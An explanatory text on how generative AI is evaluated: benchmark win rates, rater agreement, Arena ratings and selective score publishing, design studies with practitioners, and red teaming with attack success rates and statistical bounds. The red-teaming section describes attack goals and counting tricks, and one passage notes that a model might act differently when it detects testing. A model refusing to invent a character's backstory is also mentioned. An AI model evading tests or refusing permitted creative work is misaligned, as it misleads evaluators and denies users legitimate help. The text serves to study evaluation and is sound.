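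A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they most often called it acceptable but weaker. They considered about 29% of it unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. They judged 23% of it better than the human's work.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate how much time a given win rate would save. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole job by hand if it is not good enough. Ignoring the few minutes the model needs, the average time is:

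time with AI = review time + (1 − win rate) × time by hand

Reviewing the AI's work took 109 minutes on average and doing the job took 404 minutes, so AI saves time only if its win rate is above 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed experts down, while GPT-5, at 39%, would have made them about 1.12 times as fast. Nobody measured experts working this way, and the calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the expert misses.

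There is a little evidence on whether GDPval scores predict what people use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) finds that business use of its best models grew faster in departments where those models had improved more on the benchmark. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

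### How much raters agree

To measure agreement between experts on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues score each judgement as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores, so matching judgements get 1, a preference paired with a tie gets 0.5, and opposite preferences get 0. Average agreement was 71%.

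That is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would also produce some agreement. Agreement would be 50% if both experts picked at random between the model and the human, and 56% if they picked at random between the model, the human and a tie.

OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A good grader could do better than 71%. If experts split 82 to 18 on every task, two of them would agree about 70% of the time, but a grader that always matched the majority would agree with an expert 82% of the time.

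Feng and colleagues report that their doctors agreed 74% to 77% of the time, but under a looser rule. The doctors used a five-step scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and two ratings counted as agreement if they were no more than one step apart. Doctors who chose steps at random would agree 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In its simplest form, it is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

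Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance. If two raters agree in 75% of cases and chance alone would produce 65%, kappa is 0.10/0.35, or 0.29. Feng and colleagues used a version that gives more weight to large disagreements, and got values between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of their criteria and 0.09 for how easy an answer is to verify. They call most of these values moderate to high, which seems generous.

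Combining many unreliable judgements can produce a reliable ranking. If each expert has a 60% chance of preferring the better of two systems, a majority of 101 experts will pick it about 98% of the time. This works only if the experts' mistakes are independent. If they all overrate long answers, adding more experts will make a wrong result look more certain.

Agreement among LLM judges likewise does not show that they agree with experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used AI judges on GDPval tasks and found that three of them agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time. When Feng and colleagues had three models repeat the doctors' comparisons, the models mostly picked the same winner but ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the doctors'. Combining the judges into a jury, which allowed the others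 to outvote GPT-5.5, only raised the correlation to −0.07.

### Turning votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, lets anyone judge AI models. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or for a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for comparing generative AI models. The site suits open-ended work because it needs no answer key, and visitors keep bringing new requests.

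Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that faced stronger opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a rating, R. The probability that model i beats model j depends on the difference between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

A program finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. If model i has a rating of 1,270 and model j has 1,200, the exponent is −70/400, or −0.175, and 10^−0.175 is about 0.67. The probability that model i wins a vote against model j is therefore 1/1.67, or about 60%. A 10-point lead, which may span several places in the ranking, means winning about 51% of votes.

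The ratings are relative, so adding 100 points to every rating would change none of these probabilities. The formula can predict the result between two models that voters haven't compared directly. If A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, A should win about 69% of votes against C. Voters' actual preferences may not follow this pattern, because they may prefer A to B for its accuracy but C to A for its friendly tone.

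### Publishing the best of several scores

Singh and colleagues analysed data covering two million votes on the Arena. They found that it let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena.

Publishing only the highest rating from several versions of a model would raise the published score even if all the versions were identical. Each rating comes from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck. If ratings typically miss the true value by about 10 points, the highest rating among ten identical copies will on average be about 15 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them.

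Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. It is less clear how much selection has distorted the ranking overall. In one part of the paper, simulations show a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while in another they show a gain of about 50 points from testing twenty.

If the versions really differ, choosing the one voters like best is ordinary product development, and Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Arena's organisers rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that a company does not wrong its competitors by submitting more models. Arena could correct for lucky scores simply by calculating the public rating only from votes cast after the company has chosen a version. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and limit the number of versions each company can test.

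Testing more models also gives a company more data about what visitors ask and prefer. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available parameters together received 29.7%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so a company can raise its ranking partly by training models to suit Arena's visitors.

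After Cohere asked why its model appeared so rarely, Arena published a policy in December 2024 that promised to show all models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues still found large differences in these rates in early 2025.

### Style and the choice of voters

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference rankings seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. This is a fair worry when voters cannot check the answers, because a long and neatly laid-out reply may win by looking thorough. But the conclusion is too broad, since someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can see if it works.

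Arena offers a correction for style, which adds features such as length and formatting to the statistical model. With length alone, the formula becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri − bL)/400))

Here L is how much longer model i's answer is, and b is the number of rating points each unit of extra length adds, estimated from all the votes. If model i's answers are typically 100 words longer and it wins 60% of the votes, its uncorrected lead is 70 points. If 100 extra words add an estimated 50 points, its corrected lead is 20 points.

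Correcting the ranking for answer length assumes that length has no value of its own, which is often wrong. The doctors in Feng and colleagues' study tended to rate longer answers as more complete, and they may have been right. The corrected ranking shows which model people would prefer if the answers were equally long, but a user who wants a full answer may care more about the uncorrected ranking.

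Votes corrected for style can still come from an unrepresentative group of people. Suppose people over 50 make up half the population but a tenth of a website's voters, and a model wins 70% of votes from younger people and 40% from older ones. The website will show a win rate of 67%, while a representative panel would show 55%. Newer panels therefore recruit voters by characteristics such as age and ethnicity. Prolific, a company that finds participants for research, runs one called HUMAINE. The results are most useful if they also show each group separately, since an average of 55% would hide older people's preference for the other model.

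### What experts and voters notice

Experts notice faults that do not bother the person who asked. The maintainers in METR's study rejected working code because other programmers would have to read and change it later. An Arena visitor who ran the same code would probably have been satisfied. The NYU doctors noticed what was missing from an answer, which is hard for a patient who does not know what should be there.

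Arena's voters, however, know what they wanted, because they wrote the request themselves. The doctors in Feng and colleagues' study knew the specialty but not the patient, and spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison. GDPval's graders took more than an hour, but they judged the work against a written brief and never met the client. An expert reading the letter to the supplier might spot a sentence that could cause legal trouble but would not know, as the owner would, that the supplier hates formal letters.

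## Design-based evaluation with prototypes and practitioners

In design-based evaluation, researchers build a prototype, watch practitioners try to make something with it, and work out from these attempts what the model needs to do well. They can see people discover what they need as they work. For example, a business owner writing to a supplier may only remember how much the supplier hates formal letters after reading a stiff draft. Expert reviewers and voters rarely see this happen because they usually judge finished answers.

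Design-based evaluation uses prototypes and practitioners because people often notice a capability, or its absence, only when they need it. Someone who has never worked on a game might not think to test whether a video model keeps a character that the user has drawn into a scene, but a game designer would notice immediately if the character vanished.

### Building a tool to find the criteria

Researchers first choose a practice, such as how owners of small firms handle awkward correspondence. They build a prototype, perhaps just a box for the facts and a button that produces a draft. Several owners then use it for letters they need to send, while the researchers record breakdowns, where the tool stops an owner from getting on with the letter, and workarounds, where an owner uses it in a way nobody planned.

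Suppose three owners paste old emails into the box because the drafts don't reflect how the two firms normally talk to each other. The researchers might derive the criterion that a draft should match the tone of earlier correspondence. They then add a place for old emails and retest the prototype. If owners complain that the drafts mention old quarrels, the researchers need to refine the criterion.

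Design-based evaluation comes from research through design, a tradition in which researchers study a problem by making things. A related tool is the technology probe, a simple working device that researchers leave with people to see how they use it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated prototyping as one of the four principles of human-centred design, along with involving real people, solving the core problem and treating everything as part of a larger system.

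In *Blind Spot in Human-centered AI Evaluation*, van der Maden and Zhu (2024) argue that proposals for better AI evaluation often call for better criteria without explaining how to find them. They suggest that designers could keep a photo diary of a week with an AI tool, or answer short questions about it at random moments during the day. Users and researchers would then sort this material together and turn it into measures. Psychologists similarly interview employees about stress before writing a questionnaire about it. A finished questionnaire normally stays the same, but van der Maden and Zhu want users to keep revising the criteria as models change. Their paper does not test the method.

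### Starting from an example

An early study shows how product teams find criteria when nobody gives them any. In mid-2023, Subramonyam, Dieber and colleagues observed 39 professionals in the United States and India for *Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications* (2024). In each of 13 sessions, a designer, an engineer and a product manager had 60 to 70 minutes to design an application for writing marketing material, using Google's MakerSuite, a tool for trying out prompts.

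The teams took an example of the text they wanted, worked out which instructions might produce it, and compared the model's output with the example. This is a sensible way to start because people can often point to a good advertisement before they can explain why it is good.

However, the researchers saw teams fit their designs too closely to particular examples. A prompt that reproduces three good advertisements for running shoes may fail for insurance. The models were also very sensitive to wording, and the teams could not tell why a phrase had failed. Those two problems may have changed since 2023, but overfitting probably hasn't, because it comes from people looking at too few examples. A team can check for it by setting some examples aside and testing the finished prompt on them.

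The researchers chose the marketing task, so the study is better evidence of how teams write prompts than of what a model can contribute to the teams' own work.

### From game designers to measurements

Microsoft's Muse, a model that generates video game footage, is a clearer case of researchers deriving criteria from practitioners and then testing a model against them. Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues (2025), in *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*, interviewed 27 people from eight teams that make games. Three or four teammates joined each 90-minute video call and worked through a mock-up that simulated creating a game level with AI. They could request changes by describing them in words, drawing on an image or supplying an example.

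The researchers had scripted the mock-up's results, so no model was running. The designers could discuss capabilities that no model had yet, but could not run into failures the researchers had not foreseen. The researchers call the mock-up a design probe because they wanted to prompt ideas rather than test it.

Kanervisto and colleagues planned to find out what kinds of input and output designers wanted. The designers struggled with this question because they saw more urgent obstacles to using AI in their work, so the researchers analysed those obstacles instead. Designers wanted many different ideas, but only ideas that suited the physics, style and story of their game. They also worked by making small changes until something felt right. One studio's chief operating officer said, "It's hard to know what the right output is until we see it".

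From these interviews and earlier research on creativity, the team derived three capabilities to measure.

| Capability | What designers need | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | New footage that obeys the rules of the game | How closely generated videos resemble recordings of people playing |
| Diversity | Several different ways the game could continue | How closely the mix of generated controller actions resembles that of human players |
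| Persistency | Changes made by hand that stay in the game | How often an added object or character remains in the generated video |

Microsoft trained the model, WHAM, on about 500,000 recorded player sessions of the combat game *Bleeding Edge*. To test persistency, the researchers added an element to a scene, had the model generate the next second of video and checked by eye whether the element remained. An added character remained in 45% of the videos when they had edited one frame and in 85% when they had edited five. For two kinds of object, the rate rose from 58% to 86% for one and from 58% to 98% for the other. Designers who work through constant small changes might find it tedious to edit five frames each time. The added elements also came from the game itself, which made the test easier than one using elements the model had never seen.

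The diversity measure is further from what the designers asked for. It calculates the smallest change that would turn the model's collection of actions into the human one. Random actions were at a distance of 5.3 from human play, while the trained models were almost as close to it as two samples of human play are to each other. But a model that perfectly imitated existing players would get an excellent score without giving a designer any new ideas.

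The researchers checked the consistency measure against human judgement. For one version of the model, two people labelled frames as consistent or inconsistent, and their ratings improved as the automatic score did. But the evaluation consisted of measurements and demonstrations, with no second round of sessions in which designers used the model, so it does not show that higher scores help anyone design a game.

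### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine professionals who use language models in real products. The participants used EvalGen, a program that helps people build automatic checks of model outputs. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several possible checks for each one. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the program selects the checks that agree best with these marks.

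The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. It happened even when people graded some outputs before writing any criteria. Some participants also changed their earlier grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list beforehand.

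EvalGen scores a check on its coverage, the share of bad outputs it rejects, and its false failure rate, the share of good outputs it rejects. Suppose someone grades 20 draft letters and marks five as bad. If an automatic check rejects four of the bad letters and three of the 15 good ones, its coverage is 80% and its false failure rate is 20%.

Then the owner notices that some drafts thank the supplier in words better suited to a retiring employee. The owner changes five grades from good to bad, all for letters that the check had accepted. Coverage falls to 4 out of 10 (40%), and the false failure rate rises to 3 out of 10 (30%). The check now looks much worse, although neither it nor the letters have changed.

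The five changed grades lower the owner's reliability as a rater, but the new grades may well be more valid because the owner has learned something about what makes a good letter. However, people also change their minds because they are tired, or because an unusually good draft makes the next one look poor. Evaluators could test for this by mixing some early outputs back in at the end and asking raters to explain any change.

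A fixed benchmark prevents criteria drift by settling the criteria before anyone sees the outputs, but this doesn't ensure that they are the right criteria. It may be better to let raters see a varied sample of outputs first and fix the criteria once they rarely change, although a new model could still produce a kind of output that nobody has considered. With nine participants, the study was too small to show how common criteria drift is. The researchers also supplied the task, because participants' own data might have been confidential.

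### Is it the interface or the model?

When a prototype fails, researchers have to find out which part failed. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, by a team from BMW and several German universities, draws on four of the team's own studies, two of voice assistants for cars and two of image tools for designers, one of which was tested on paper. The team identified five challenges and made 18 recommendations, including those in the table.

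| Challenge | What happened in the studies | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| People fall back on familiar habits | Some designers typed prompts although they could also sketch | Let participants practise with every type of input first |
| Realistic prototypes are hard to control | Working prototypes were slow or gave unexpected answers | Match the realism to the research question and prepare backup outputs |
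| Feedback is hard to interpret | Drivers repeated commands, unsure if the car had heard them | Show immediately what the system has registered |
| Usability questionnaires mix up different causes | Invented answers and delays affected ratings of the interface | Ask about trust and intentions too, and interview participants |
| Interface faults and model faults look alike | Sketches sometimes produced irrelevant images | Log inputs, outputs and delays, and label known failures |

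The last challenge matters most for claims about capability. Suppose a designer draws an arrow to show that a lamp should lean left, but the tool produces an upright one. The software may have lost the arrow or passed it to the model with poor instructions. The model may be unable to interpret arrows, or may have failed only this time. Or the drawing may have been unclear. In the study of the working image tool, participants sometimes blamed their own "bad writing".

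Researchers can use a log to rule out some of these explanations. If the software did not send the arrow to the model, the fault is in the interface. If it did, researchers can send the same input ten more times. Getting a leaning lamp in nine of the ten results would suggest that the first result was bad luck. If all ten lamps are upright, the cause is probably the model or the instructions sent with the sketch, and trying different instructions would help to show which.

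The BMW team used similar methods on a smaller scale. In one car study, it separated out the sessions in which the assistant had invented something, to see which usability ratings reflected the interface. In the study of the working image tool, it recorded which model had produced each picture, to distinguish a slow model from a hesitant user. The team also recommends asking people after each task what they expected the system to do, since logs don't show intentions.

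Even perfect logs would not completely separate faults in the model from faults in the interface, because a fault in the model can change how people use the interface. For example, if the model fails to follow a designer's first sketch, the designer may type all later instructions. Researchers can avoid this problem with a paper prototype, which shows how designers would like to give instructions but not whether a model can follow them.

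The recommendations are sensible, but the evidence for some of them is thin. The team advises researchers not to emphasise that a tool uses AI, because participants seemed to explore more in the car studies, which introduced the assistants by what they did. In the image studies, which mentioned AI, designers often just typed prompts. But these studies also differed in the type of product and the participants' habits, so how the tools were introduced may have made little difference. The team suggests experiments to compare introductions directly.

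### When practitioners' criteria become a benchmark

Researchers can also turn practitioners' judgement into a benchmark. Koenitz, Eladhari and Barbara developed one in 2024 with professional designers of interactive digital narratives, stories whose course the audience can influence. It began with 15 kinds of design task, such as branching dialogue, puzzles and maps. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) describes the latest version, which has 20 kinds of task and which anyone can run on a website.

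Four AI raters now score each result for inspiration, training and production in place of the designers. They imitate members of the original committee, including a "terse director" and a senior narrative designer. Claude Sonnet 5 plays all four roles for most tasks. Claude Opus 5 came first with 12.04 points out of 15, and Claude models took the top four places.

The software hides which model produced each result, but a model acting as judge may still favour a style like its own. For music and video, Koenitz and colleagues prevent models from rating work by models from their own family. They should do the same for text, especially since GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers in the medical comparison by Feng and colleagues.

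For this version, the researchers compared only the separate raters for factual accuracy and bias with human opinion. One person with relevant experience reviewed each combination of country, decade and identity. The Swedish reviewer largely agreed with the AI raters, but the Thai reviewer found false claims that the raters had marked only as unverified. The Thai reviewer also noticed that the text left out critical political events, which only someone who knew Thai political history could have detected. An AI rater can therefore use experts' criteria and still lack the knowledge to catch such problems.

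The benchmark also made it hard to tell whether a low score was the fault of the model or the prompt. Several models scored below 3 out of 5 on tasks that required them to fill gaps in an unfinished story. One declined to explain a character's childhood fear of bananas because that would have meant making things up. The researchers solved this by telling the models to act as narrative designers who invent content. Without that change, readers might have concluded from the scores that the models lacked imagination, when they had only misunderstood the request.

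Researchers often evaluate generated music with the Fréchet Audio Distance, a single number for how far the music's statistical features are from those of a reference collection. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lerch argues that automatic scores like this often fail to measure the musical qualities that matter and hide trade-offs between them. He proposes a separate profile for each genre or use, such as music for advertisements, with its own reference recordings and measures. Results would appear on several axes instead of in one ranking, and a group of institutions and community members would approve, update and retire the profiles.

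Lerch's proposal keeps automatic measurement, so it is more a reform of benchmarks than an example of design-based evaluation. His benchmarks and design-based evaluation could work well together. For example, if composers found in prototype sessions that a model kept changing bars they had already finished, the profile for their genre could include a measure of this.

### Evaluation as interpretation

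Some humanities scholars would go further and give up the search for a complete set of tests. *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. One of that theory's main ideas is that people understand a whole work through its parts and each part through the whole. A reader might interpret one line of a poem, revise their view of the poem and then read the line differently. Criteria drift is much the same process, with a set of outputs in place of the poem.

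Kommers and colleagues conclude that no comprehensive set of tasks can measure how well a model produces cultural work, because that work means too many different things in different places. Their argument has three premises. The first is that meaning depends on context. *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, means something different to a reader today than it did to one in nineteenth-century America. The second is that several interpretations can be valid at once. The third is that ambiguity can be valuable, since a poem with only one possible reading would lose much of its richness.

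They still want benchmarks, but ones that run over several exchanges, include people, and assess whether a response suits its cultural setting. They also argue that generative models themselves "do" interpretation, though not as humans do. This claim is more contentious, but the case for better evaluation does not depend on it, because a letter can mean different things to different suppliers however the model produced it.

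The conclusion is convincing for a universal ranking of models, but models can still be ranked for a particular purpose. A magazine editor can choose the best of ten poems for the next issue without claiming to measure the quality of poetry in general. Even when several readings are valid, some objections are matters of fact rather than taste and hold in any context. For example, the Thai reviewer also found a false assumption that women in Thailand faced military conscription.

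### How far the findings reach

A more practical objection to design-based evaluation is that its findings are specific to the people and products studied. The Muse team recruited studios from a Microsoft programme for start-ups and required them to be using AI tools or planning to. Designers who did not want to use AI might have named different needs, and novelists or architects certainly could. Kanervisto and colleagues expect their three criteria to apply to other media, but tested them on only one game.

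How much this matters depends on the claim. A character disappearing from one designer's scene shows that the model can lose characters, but not how often it does. Researchers can then look for the same fault elsewhere.

The findings also depend on who does the research. Another team might have drawn different themes from the same interviews, and Microsoft had an obvious interest in criteria that its model could meet. Benchmark makers make subjective choices too, but others can rerun their tests, while a design study is harder to repeat even with the same model. Researchers can reduce the problem by having a second team analyse the transcripts independently and by asking participants whether the criteria reflect what they meant. The designers in the Muse study made the researchers abandon their original question, which is somewhat reassuring because it shows that participants could influence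 the result.

Sessions with one prototype cannot rank models, but once researchers have derived criteria, they can measure several models against them. The Muse team did this with different versions of its own model. The largest version, which produced sharper images, did better on consistency than the next largest but slightly worse on diversity. The researchers suspected that training had put too little weight on the player's actions, and when they increased that weight, diversity improved.

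## Qualitative red teaming

In qualitative red teaming, people look for a system's faults on purpose and describe the ones they find, whereas designers who try out a prototype run into its faults while making something.

### A session from start to finish

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in unusual detail. They studied what chatbots say about graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans consider inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. Outsiders can easily miss this prejudice because it looks like a fair judgement of merit, so the researchers recruited people who had experienced it.

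The researchers advertised on two online forums, warned that the material might be offensive, and received 117 applications. Applicants described their experience of the stereotype and answered questions about symptoms of trauma. The researchers turned away seven people whom the work might have harmed, and selected 20 participants.

Each session began with a 20-minute briefing on bias in AI, the purpose of red teaming, and how to record and rate a failure. Participants then spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, to produce harmful statements about graduates like them. For each attempt, they saved the conversation, marked the decisive passage, named the stereotype, rated how clearly the chatbot had broken the rule, and explained their rating. They could also say they were unable to judge. After a break, the researchers interviewed them for 30 to 60 minutes.

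Participants made 82 attempts and considered 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Because they both chose and judged the attempts, the 63% success rate is weak evidence about the chatbots. The participants' explanations are more useful, since a developer can learn from them why a remark that seems harmless to an outsider is insulting.

Researchers turn such records into findings by coding them: they give each notable passage a short label, then group the labels into themes. Suppose testers probe a letter-writing assistant. One draft cites a contract clause that does not exist, another accuses the supplier of late deliveries that the owner never mentioned, and a third reveals a rival supplier's prices. An analyst might group the first two under "invents reasons for ending the contract" and put the third under "reveals confidential information". The first theme might lead testers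 to check whether the assistant also invents reasons in letters that dismiss an employee. In Kim and colleagues' study, three researchers coded the interviews independently, and the whole team then revised the themes over several rounds of discussion.

Participants became more distressed and came to think that others had a lower opinion of their group, although their own self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of them. The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from thinking about the prejudice for 45 minutes rather than from the chatbots' replies. Despite their distress, 14 of the 20 participants said they would have liked more time.

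### Who does the testing

The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for people who play the attacker, and AI companies took it from them.

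Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six early exercises. In one, Anthropic had crowdworkers attack an early model and published all 38,961 attacks. Crowdworkers and members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Companies gave experts in fields such as law, healthcare and national security more freedom and apparently more time, and two of the exercises continued for six or seven months before the model's release.

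The best-known public exercise took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges, such as getting a model to make a mistake in arithmetic or invent an American law. The follow-up in 2024 was closer to professional testing. Participants examined a single model and looked for flaws that its model card, a document describing what the model should be good at, did not mention, as a winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. (CSET is a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.)

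Most testers in red-teaming exercises have been Western, and many have tested only in English. Singapore's government held an event in November 2024 to find harms specific to other cultures and languages, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024).

The choice of testers largely determines which failures red teaming finds. A doctor can recognise dangerous medical advice that sounds plausible, and a graduate of a regional university can recognise a slight that the doctor would overlook. Testers at a convention bring a greater variety of ideas but have little time to pursue any of them.

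### Failures that nobody had listed

The main strength of red teaming is that testers can follow up anything odd they notice, whereas a benchmark can test only for failures its makers have thought of. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

People talk to chatbots much as they talk to each other, mentioning their preferences and personal circumstances, and a model may then tell them what they want to hear. The organisers' report on the DEF CON challenge, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), warns that ordinary users can therefore get a false answer without trying to. None of the 21 challenges covered this problem.

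A single documented failure can justify action. If a letter-writing assistant has once revealed a rival supplier's prices, its developer has reason to investigate, whatever the failure rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". The proof depends on the tester correctly judging that the response was a failure, and it doesn't show how often customers will encounter the problem.

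### Comparing attack success rates

In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from their work at Microsoft, including that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". Researchers still often summarise red teaming as an attack success rate, the share of attacks judged successful, and use it to rank models or attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these comparisons are sound only if the goals, sampling and judging match.

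In one case they examine, a research team had compared two methods of attacking the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the team generated 392 responses to each harmful request and in effect counted a success if any of them was harmful. For the second, it generated only one response per request. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is:

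1 − 0.99^392 = 98%

The same attack on the same model could therefore have a success rate of 1% or 98%, depending on the counting rule. The second method might even be better, but to find out, the team would have had to give both methods the same number of attempts.

The goals can also be wrong. Another team compiled 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, answering seven might, and answering two would not. An attack that got a model to answer all ten would have a 100% success rate, even though only one answer would be a clear violation.

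Finally, the judge may make different mistakes on different systems. The reported rate depends on the true rate and on two properties of the judge:

reported rate = true rate × share of harmful responses caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless responses wrongly flagged

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems are equally unsafe and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The table shows error rates that produce this result.

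| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful responses | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Researchers have to check the judge against reliable labels for each system separately, but few do.

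If used to rank models, the DEF CON figures would fail all of these conditions. The judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%, but contestants submitted only conversations in which they thought they had succeeded. The accepted submissions made up 15% of all 17,469 conversations. Contestants also chose their own challenges. They held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number and only 191 about inconsistent treatment of minority groups, a difference that reflects the contestants more than the models. OODA Loop reports that the systems also differed in kind, with some companies supplying research models that had little safety training and others supplying products with additional safety layers.

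### When testers find nothing

Developers would often like to conclude from a clean result that a system is safe. Statistics allows a limited version of this conclusion if the tests are a random sample. Suppose the developer of the letter-writing assistant draws 300 requests at random from all those that customers sent last year, runs each one once and finds no draft with an invented debt. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is:

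(1 − p)^n

A system that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300, or 4.9%, chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, and a system that fails more often has a smaller chance. A developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

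In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this bound to argue against both complacency and cynicism about safety tests. A few hundred suitable prompts give useful evidence about failures that occur 1% of the time. For rare and catastrophic failures, a clean result from the same prompts is almost no evidence of safety, because even an unsafe model would probably pass.

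Suppose that instead of drawing a sample, the developer asks a lawyer to spend a week trying to make the assistant invent debts. The lawyer sends 300 requests, revising each one in light of the last reply, and also finds nothing. The bound does not apply, because multiplying 0.99 by itself 300 times assumes that each request has an independent chance of exposing a failure. If the lawyer starts with a bad idea, the next 50 variations on it may all be useless for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, and a second trial would need someone else to start from the beginning.

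The lawyer's requests are also not a sample of what customers send, so if 30 of the 300 had produced an invented debt, it would not follow that customers would see one in 10% of their letters. Even a random sample of last year's letters from small firms would provide little evidence of how the assistant would perform in a hospital.

A clean result from a skilled tester can still be strong evidence that a system is acceptable. Its strength depends on how much more often the tester reports a serious fault in an unsafe system than in an acceptable one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, the tester reports serious faults in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result then has a probability of 10% if the system is unsafe and 90% if it is acceptable, so someone who began with even odds should put the chance that it is unsafe at 10%. If the tester instead reports serious faults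 in 85% of acceptable systems, the chance falls only to 40%.

A developer can estimate the first figure by giving the tester a system known to have the fault. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their testers find the fault. The second figure is harder to estimate because it requires a system known to be acceptable. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere, which may be false if it can detect that it is being tested.

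Fixed sets of prompts can also violate the assumption of independence. If a benchmark has 300 prompts, written as ten variations on each of 30 templates, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones.

### Vague goals and unwelcome findings

Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming comes close to "security theater" when companies and regulators treat it as an answer to every risk. They reviewed six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what should happen afterwards. Companies often asked testers to look for broadly "harmful" behaviour, hoping for varied results. But testers with little time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, so harder ones may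 have gone untested.

Companies published examples of failures from only half of the six exercises, and none disclosed the full cost. All six found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. The exercises could still have been useful, because a company may fix a fault instead of cancelling a release. However, Feffer and colleagues often could not tell from the public reports whether the fixes had worked.

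They also criticise researchers for concentrating on risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Of the 104 papers, 69 covered only these risks, while 19 covered only risks that nobody would defend, such as leaking private data. This criticism is less convincing for human red teaming. A program can often check whether a model has leaked a card number, whereas people have to decide whether a remark is demeaning, so it makes sense to spend their time on the disputed cases.

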